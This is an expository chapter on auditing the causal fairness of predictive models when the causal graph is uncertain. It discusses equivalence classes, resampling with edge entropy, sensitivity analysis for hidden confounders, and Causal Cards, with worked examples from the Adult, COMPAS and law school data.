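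## Drawing conclusions when the graph is uncertain

Discovery methods produced different graphs from the Adult and COMPAS records, and an auditor usually can't tell which graph is right. The auditor can still draw some conclusions, and the safest are those that hold in every graph consistent with the data.

### Claims that hold in every graph

The attribute may affect a variable in some graphs of an equivalence class but not in others. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sorts variables by whether the attribute affects them in every graph, in only some, or in none. A model that uses only variables the attribute affects in none of the graphs is counterfactually fair whichever graph in the class is true.

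For example, let marital status be the sensitive attribute, with undirected edges to education and weekly hours, each of which has an arrow into income. If no edge joins education and hours, the two undirected edges can't both be directed into marital status, because that would create a new collider. At least one must point away, so marital status affects income in every graph, although the data don't show whether it does so through education, hours or both. If an edge does join education and hours, both undirected edges can be directed into marital status, so marital status may not affect income.

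The general test works as follows:

1. Find every path from the attribute to the variable on which no arrow points back towards the attribute. Ignore paths with a shortcut, meaning an edge between two variables that aren't next to each other on the path.
2. List the attribute's neighbours on these paths. If there are none, the attribute affects the variable in no graph.
3. If the attribute has an arrow into a listed neighbour, or if two listed neighbours are not joined to each other, it affects the variable in every graph.
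4. Otherwise, it affects the variable in only some graphs.

Sex is an easier case because nothing in the data causes it, so all its edges point outwards. Suppose the graph has sex → education and an undirected edge between education and occupation. If an edge joins sex and occupation, sex affects occupation directly. If not, the undirected edge must point towards occupation to avoid a new collider at education, so sex affects occupation through education. Zuo and colleagues proved that when nothing causes the attribute, the graph always shows whether the attribute affects a given variable.

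This is enough to assess counterfactual fairness, which counts every path, but not path-specific fairness. If sex has arrows to education and to marital status, and an undirected edge joins those two, some of the possible graphs contain the path sex → education → marital status → income and others don't. In the Adult study by Binkytė and colleagues, the presence of that path determined whether about 12 percentage points of the income gap counted as explained or unfair.

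Zuo and colleagues tested their method on 100 random graphs of each of four sizes. They measured unfairness as the average change in a prediction when the attribute changes. These are the results for graphs with 10 variables:

| Variables the model uses | Unfairness | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.288 | 0.621 |
| All except the attribute | 0.200 | 0.637 |
| Those the attribute may not affect | 0.023 | 1.031 |
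| Those it doesn't affect in the true graph | 0 | 1.065 |
| Those it affects in no graph | 0 | 1.137 |

Most of the lost accuracy comes from the fairness criterion, since even a model built from the true graph has an error of 1.065. Not knowing the true graph adds only 0.072 to that error.

However, the researchers derived each equivalence class from the true graph instead of learning it from data. A learned class can be wrong and make unsafe variables look safe. In records of 395 mathematics students, GES found that sex affected only weekday drinking, weekend drinking, going out and study time. A model using the other variables had an error of 3.51, compared with 3.49 for a model using all the variables, and its unfairness was zero. But the unfairness was calculated on the assumption that the learned graph is right, so it would be zero however many arrows from sex GES had missed. With the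 usual score and so few records, GES adds an arrow only if it improves the fit per record by about 70 times the minimum required in the Adult data, so it can easily miss a weak effect of sex.

### Using variables the attribute may affect

Sometimes the attribute affects everything. In a dataset of 32,581 borrowers, the learned graph had no variable that age didn't affect, so the strict method had nothing to predict from. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, let the model use every variable and penalise the effect of the attribute instead. They adopt a criterion called interventional fairness. The analyst names admissible variables X, such as physical strength for a construction job, and sets them to the same values x for everyone. The predictions must then have the same distribution whatever the attribute is:

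P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a), do(X = x)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′), do(X = x))

Here "do" marks an intervention. The criterion concerns populations, so the analyst doesn't need to know any individual's noise terms. The analyst can compute both sides unless an undirected edge joins the attribute or an admissible variable to a variable that is neither. For example, if education is admissible and marital status isn't, an undirected edge between them prevents the computation.

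When that happens, Zuo and colleagues try each possible direction for the edges in question, compute the unfairness in each case, and penalise the average. The average is a poor guide for an auditor, because a model with an unfairness of 0.2 in one case and zero in three others would average 0.05, even though 0.2 might be the true value. Zuo and colleagues also say that their method doesn't yet work for path-specific fairness, because nested counterfactuals such as Y(1, M(0)) are difficult to compute from a partially directed graph. Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, aims to meet the same criterion as Zuo and colleagues, but uses a graph over clusters of variables, which is much easier to learn than a graph over single variables.

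Su, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, use the worst case instead of the average. They list the sets of variables that the attribute might affect, estimate the effect on predictions for each set, and report the smallest and largest values. In a simulation, their bounds contained the true effect for all four groups of people, but for three groups the bounds also contained zero. For one of these three, the true effect was 0.211 and the bounds ran from −0.023 to 0.232, so an auditor couldn't have told whether there was an effect.

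They then adjust a model's predictions, partly at random, to keep the worst case within a chosen limit. On the Adult data, this lowered unfairness from 0.193 to 0.043 and accuracy from 78.7% to 75.3%. This is not an impressive result, because predicting a low income for everyone in the full Adult file would be right about 76% of the time with no unfairness. On COMPAS, unfairness fell from 0.232 to 0.048 and accuracy from 68.3% to 65.2%.

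For these real datasets, Su and colleagues picked a graph at random from the class PC had learned and treated it as the truth. The test therefore covers uncertainty within the class but not mistakes by PC. They also removed any arrows that pointed into the sensitive attribute. If PC had drawn an arrow from occupation to sex, reversing it would have been better, because removing it discards an association PC found in the data. Once an analyst accepts that no other variable in the dataset causes sex or race, the 2022 proof leaves no doubt about which variables they affect, so this kind of bound adds little.

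### Relearning the graph from resampled data

Another random sample of people might have produced a different equivalence class. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* describes a way to measure this variation:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the training records, with replacement, so that some people appear twice and others not at all.
2. Learn an equivalence class from it with BOSS (best order score search), an algorithm that tries different orders of the variables, subject to any background knowledge.
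3. List every graph in that class and fit linear equations to each.
4. Repeat for many samples and pool the graphs.
5. With each graph, change the sensitive attribute of every person in a separate test set, and count how many of the model's decisions switch.
6. Report the average switch rate and the range that contains 95% of the graphs' results.

The researchers also measure how much the graphs disagree. If a share p of the pooled graphs contains a particular arrow, the arrow's entropy is

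H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

An arrow's entropy is zero if all the graphs agree on it and highest if half of them have it. Adding up the entropies of all the arrows that appear in any graph, then dividing by the number of such arrows times ln 2, gives a score between 0 and 1. For three arrows found in 100%, 90% and 50% of the graphs, the score is 0.49.

They first tried the method on simulated data with a binary attribute A and two other variables, X₁ and X₂, using 100 resamples. These are the results for a logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, when A changes from 0 to 1:

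| Background knowledge | Graphs | Entropy | Negative decisions that switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 327 | 0.77 | 20.5% (0 to 60.0%) |
| A comes first | 109 | 0.37 | 57.9% (50.0 to 66.7%) |
| A doesn't affect X₁ | 209 | 0.54 | 0.4% (0 to 6.7%) |

The published counts and entropies match exactly if 91 of the resamples gave the chain A — X₁ — X₂ and the other nine gave a triangle, with every pair of variables joined. The chain represents three possible directed graphs and the triangle six, which makes 91 × 3 + 9 × 6 = 327 graphs. A affects X₁ in 118 of these, or 36%. If about 58% of negative decisions switch in those graphs and almost none do in the others, the average is about 21%, close to the published figure.

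The 20.5% therefore averages two incompatible answers, with weights that depend mainly on how many graphs each class contains. The range from 0 to 60% is more informative, but it isn't an ordinary confidence interval, because resamples that leave more edges undirected contribute more graphs.

The last row of the table shows the risk of wrongly forbidding an arrow. With the arrow from A to X₁ forbidden, the audit found no discrimination and reported a narrow range. But by the same counts, every graph learned with A first had that arrow, so forbidding it was almost certainly a mistake.

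For COMPAS, the researchers trained models to predict reoffending without using race. When they put race, sex and age first and allowed no arrows among them, entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.26, but in the part of the graph that race affects, it rose from 0.26 to 0.33. With logistic regression, changing white defendants' race to African-American switched 26.5% of their predictions from "won't reoffend" to "will" (24.5% to 29.1%). The reverse change switched 39.1% of African-American defendants' predictions from "will" to "won't" (37.4% to 41.7%).

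With a gradient-boosted classifier, the rate for white defendants was 28.8%, with a range from 28.8% to 28.8%. This range is misleadingly narrow because the method resamples the data used to learn the graphs but keeps the same test set. Only about 490 people in the test set were white, so sampling error alone would be about four percentage points either way.

### Whether the time order produced the Adult verdict

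In the Adult data, the audit's result depended on background knowledge. Without any, the audit suggested no discrimination by sex, but with wide uncertainty. The researchers then required age, native country, race and sex to come before all other variables in the graph and allowed no arrows among those four. With these constraints, the audit found with high confidence that the models were unfair to women, even though the learned graphs varied more than before (entropy rose from 0.50 to 0.67).

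The records were the same both times, so the time order changed the conclusion. Without the time order, the algorithm could draw arrows into sex. If sex has no outgoing arrows in the graph, changing a person's sex alters nothing else. The models didn't take sex as an input, so their predictions don't change either. With the time order, edges between sex and later variables can only point away from sex, so associations in the data appear in the graph as effects of sex.

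Occupation can't cause sex, so an audit is more informative if it excludes graphs where it does. But the edges that remain aren't necessarily causal, even if they fit the time order. BOSS assumes that the data have no selection bias. If the gap in marriage rates between men and women in the Adult dataset comes from whom the survey included, every resample repeats the error of treating it as an effect of sex.

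The researchers suggest that entropy can help test an assumption, because a rise would show that the data don't support it. By that rule, the Adult data would count against the idea that sex comes before occupation. But a false assumption can also lower entropy, because entropy measures how much the graphs agree, and they can agree because they share that assumption. In the simulation, entropy in the part of the graph that A affects was 0.37 with the correct order but 0.26 when the researchers forbade an arrow that was almost certainly real.

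The Adult figures also contain an error. The researchers used only 10 resamples, which can give at most 10 distinct equivalence classes, but they report 29 with the time order. They also list only 16 graphs in total, although 29 classes would contain at least 29. The number may have been copied from the COMPAS results, which also give 29 classes. Until the researchers correct it, readers can't tell how many different structures support the confident verdict.

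### Hidden causes

Resampling can't reveal a cause that nobody recorded. In the earlier example, because family wealth wasn't recorded, the formulas produced direct and indirect effects of sex that didn't exist. Each resample would contain the same misleading pattern, and more records would only narrow the range around the wrong answer.

Sensitivity analysis measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. The analyst assumes a strength, recomputes the effect, and increases the strength until the finding disappears. An expert then judges whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, trace the idea to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. They explain that the analyst has to try different strengths because the data usually can't determine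 the true one.

Their method represents a hidden cause as a correlation between two variables' noise terms. They applied it to the law school data with a model that uses only the parts of students' earlier grades and test scores that its equations don't explain. If family wealth raises both grades and test scores, those parts are correlated, and the model may no longer be fair. Their test has three steps:

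1. Fit the equations with no correlation and train the fair model.
2. Refit the equations with an assumed correlation, and use them to compute each student's record with a different race.
3. Compare the fair model's predictions for the actual and altered records, and average the squared differences.

Unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, then changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9. The researchers suspect that a slight error in the model caused the initial jump, rather than the confounding. At every correlation they tried, the fair model scored better than two others, one using all the variables and one using all except race. But this comparison is weaker than it looks, because they scored the fair model by how much its predictions changed with race, and the other two by how far their predictions were from the fair model's.

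There is also reason to expect small values here. If the equations are linear and nothing causes race, a hidden cause of grades and test scores doesn't change the total effect of race on either, so the fair model stays fair at any correlation. Only nonlinear equations can make it unfair. This result doesn't hold in general for path-specific effects, because they depend on dividing the total effect correctly among the paths. Kilbertus and colleagues outline a path-specific version, in which the model uses fair variables as recorded and only the unexplained part of unfair ones.

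### How strong a hidden cause must be

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, derive bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects in the standard fairness model. Their bounds use a number Γ (gamma), which limits how unevenly a hidden cause can be distributed between the groups. If p is a group's share of the population and u is a value of the hidden cause, then

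1 / ((1 − Γ)p + Γ) ≤ P(u | a) / P(u | do(a)) ≤ 1 / ((1 − 1/Γ)p + 1/Γ)

The middle term compares how common u is among people in group a with how common it would be if everyone were in group a. If Γ is 1, the two must be equal, so there is no hidden confounding.

Suppose that two racial groups of equal size have high-income rates of 38% and 22%, and that family background may affect both a person's racial classification and their income. With p = 0.5, the limits become 2/(1 + Γ) and 2Γ/(1 + Γ). They imply that:

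- if everyone belonged to the first group, the rate would be at least 0.38 × (1 + Γ)/(2Γ)
- if everyone belonged to the second group, the rate would be at most 0.22 × (1 + Γ)/2

The two rates are equal, at 30%, when Γ = 0.38/0.22 = 1.73. With any hidden cause that has a smaller Γ, the first group still has an advantage.

A hidden cause would just reach this limit if it were a family background shared by half of the population, including 63% of the first group and 37% of the second. Of the people with this background, 60% would earn a high income whatever their race, and nobody without it would. The observed rates of high income would then be 38% and 22%, even though race had no effect. No real family background determines income so completely, so a realistic one would have to be distributed even more unevenly between the groups to explain the whole gap.

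Schröder and colleagues consider hidden causes that link the attribute to the outcome, to the mediators or to the measured confounders. These do not include family wealth when it affects education and income but not sex, although this kind of confounding is one of the main threats to separating direct from indirect effects.

Similar arithmetic still gives a rough check. In the first version of the degree example, 20% of men and 10% of women without degrees had high incomes. For family wealth alone to explain that difference, it would have to be at least twice as common among those men as among those women. Among people with degrees, where the rates were 50% and 40%, it would have to be at least 1.25 times as common among the men. In the earlier wealth example, women with degrees were more likely than men with degrees to come from wealthy families, so wealth created a false penalty for men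 instead of a false advantage.

Kareem and Çeliktaş applied sensitivity analysis to their simulated lending decisions. Even with the strongest hidden cause they tested, the lower limit on the share of decisions that changed with gender along forbidden paths was about 21%, well above their 5% threshold. This supports the finding only for hidden causes up to that strength. The analysis also assumes that the graph's arrows are correct, and omitting the direct arrow had almost eliminated the measured harm in the same simulation. An auditor worried about both hidden causes and wrong arrows could repeat the sensitivity analysis on each graph from the resampled data, which would usually widen the range.

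Statistical measures of fairness need no causal graph, but they can be unreliable too. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman (2024) tested the most common parity measures with three kinds of classifier on 14 datasets and found that even minor biases in the data could undermine the fairness assessments.

### Causal Cards

These qualifications can disappear when an analyst's findings reach a manager or regulator. "This method found no path from race to income" easily becomes "race doesn't affect income". To prevent this, Khadija Zanna and three colleagues propose a standard form called a Causal Card in *Causal Humility*. It has six fields, which they filled in for their Adult analysis:

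| Field | What the analyst records | Adult example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision context and claim | The setting, the people, the intended use and the exact claim | Whether sex, race, age and marital status have causal paths to income |
| Causal representation | The graphs considered and where they came from | Graphs learned by PC, GES and FCI |
| Assumptions and omissions | Anything that could change the interpretation | No data on discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education |
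| Stability and contestability | Whether the claim holds in other plausible graphs, and what changes it | Several paths from sex with PC, a direct one with GES, none settled with FCI |
| Epistemic status | Stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved | Assumption-sensitive / unresolved |
| Governance response | What the institution does as a result | No firm claim about discrimination from a single graph |

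A claim is "stable" if it holds across the alternatives, "assumption-sensitive" if it depends on a disputed choice, and "unresolved" if the evidence doesn't settle it. These labels have no numerical thresholds. They apply to individual claims, not whole graphs, so one graph can support a stable claim about sex and leave a claim about race unresolved. The response can be further review, monitoring, restricted use or a refusal to give a verdict. A serious possible harm may justify precautions even before anyone has proved its cause.

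The main weakness is that no rule determines which graphs to compare, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, the claim that sex directly affects income would be stable if they compared only their PC and GES graphs, which both contain an arrow from sex to income. Adding their FCI graph makes the claim unresolved. Adding the PC graph from Binkytė and colleagues, which has no direct arrow, makes it assumption-sensitive.

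An institution could therefore choose its comparisons to get the label it wants. *Causal Humility* warns that institutions may play down uncertainty when they want a system approved and emphasise it when they want to postpone a remedy. It would help to fix the list of graphs in advance and require a reason for each one. The Adult example gives neither reasons nor a time order, although a time order changed the verdict in the resampling study.

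Zanna and her colleagues have not tested the cards with analysts, auditors or the people affected by decisions. Nobody yet knows whether a manager who reads "unresolved" will investigate further or take it as permission to carry on.
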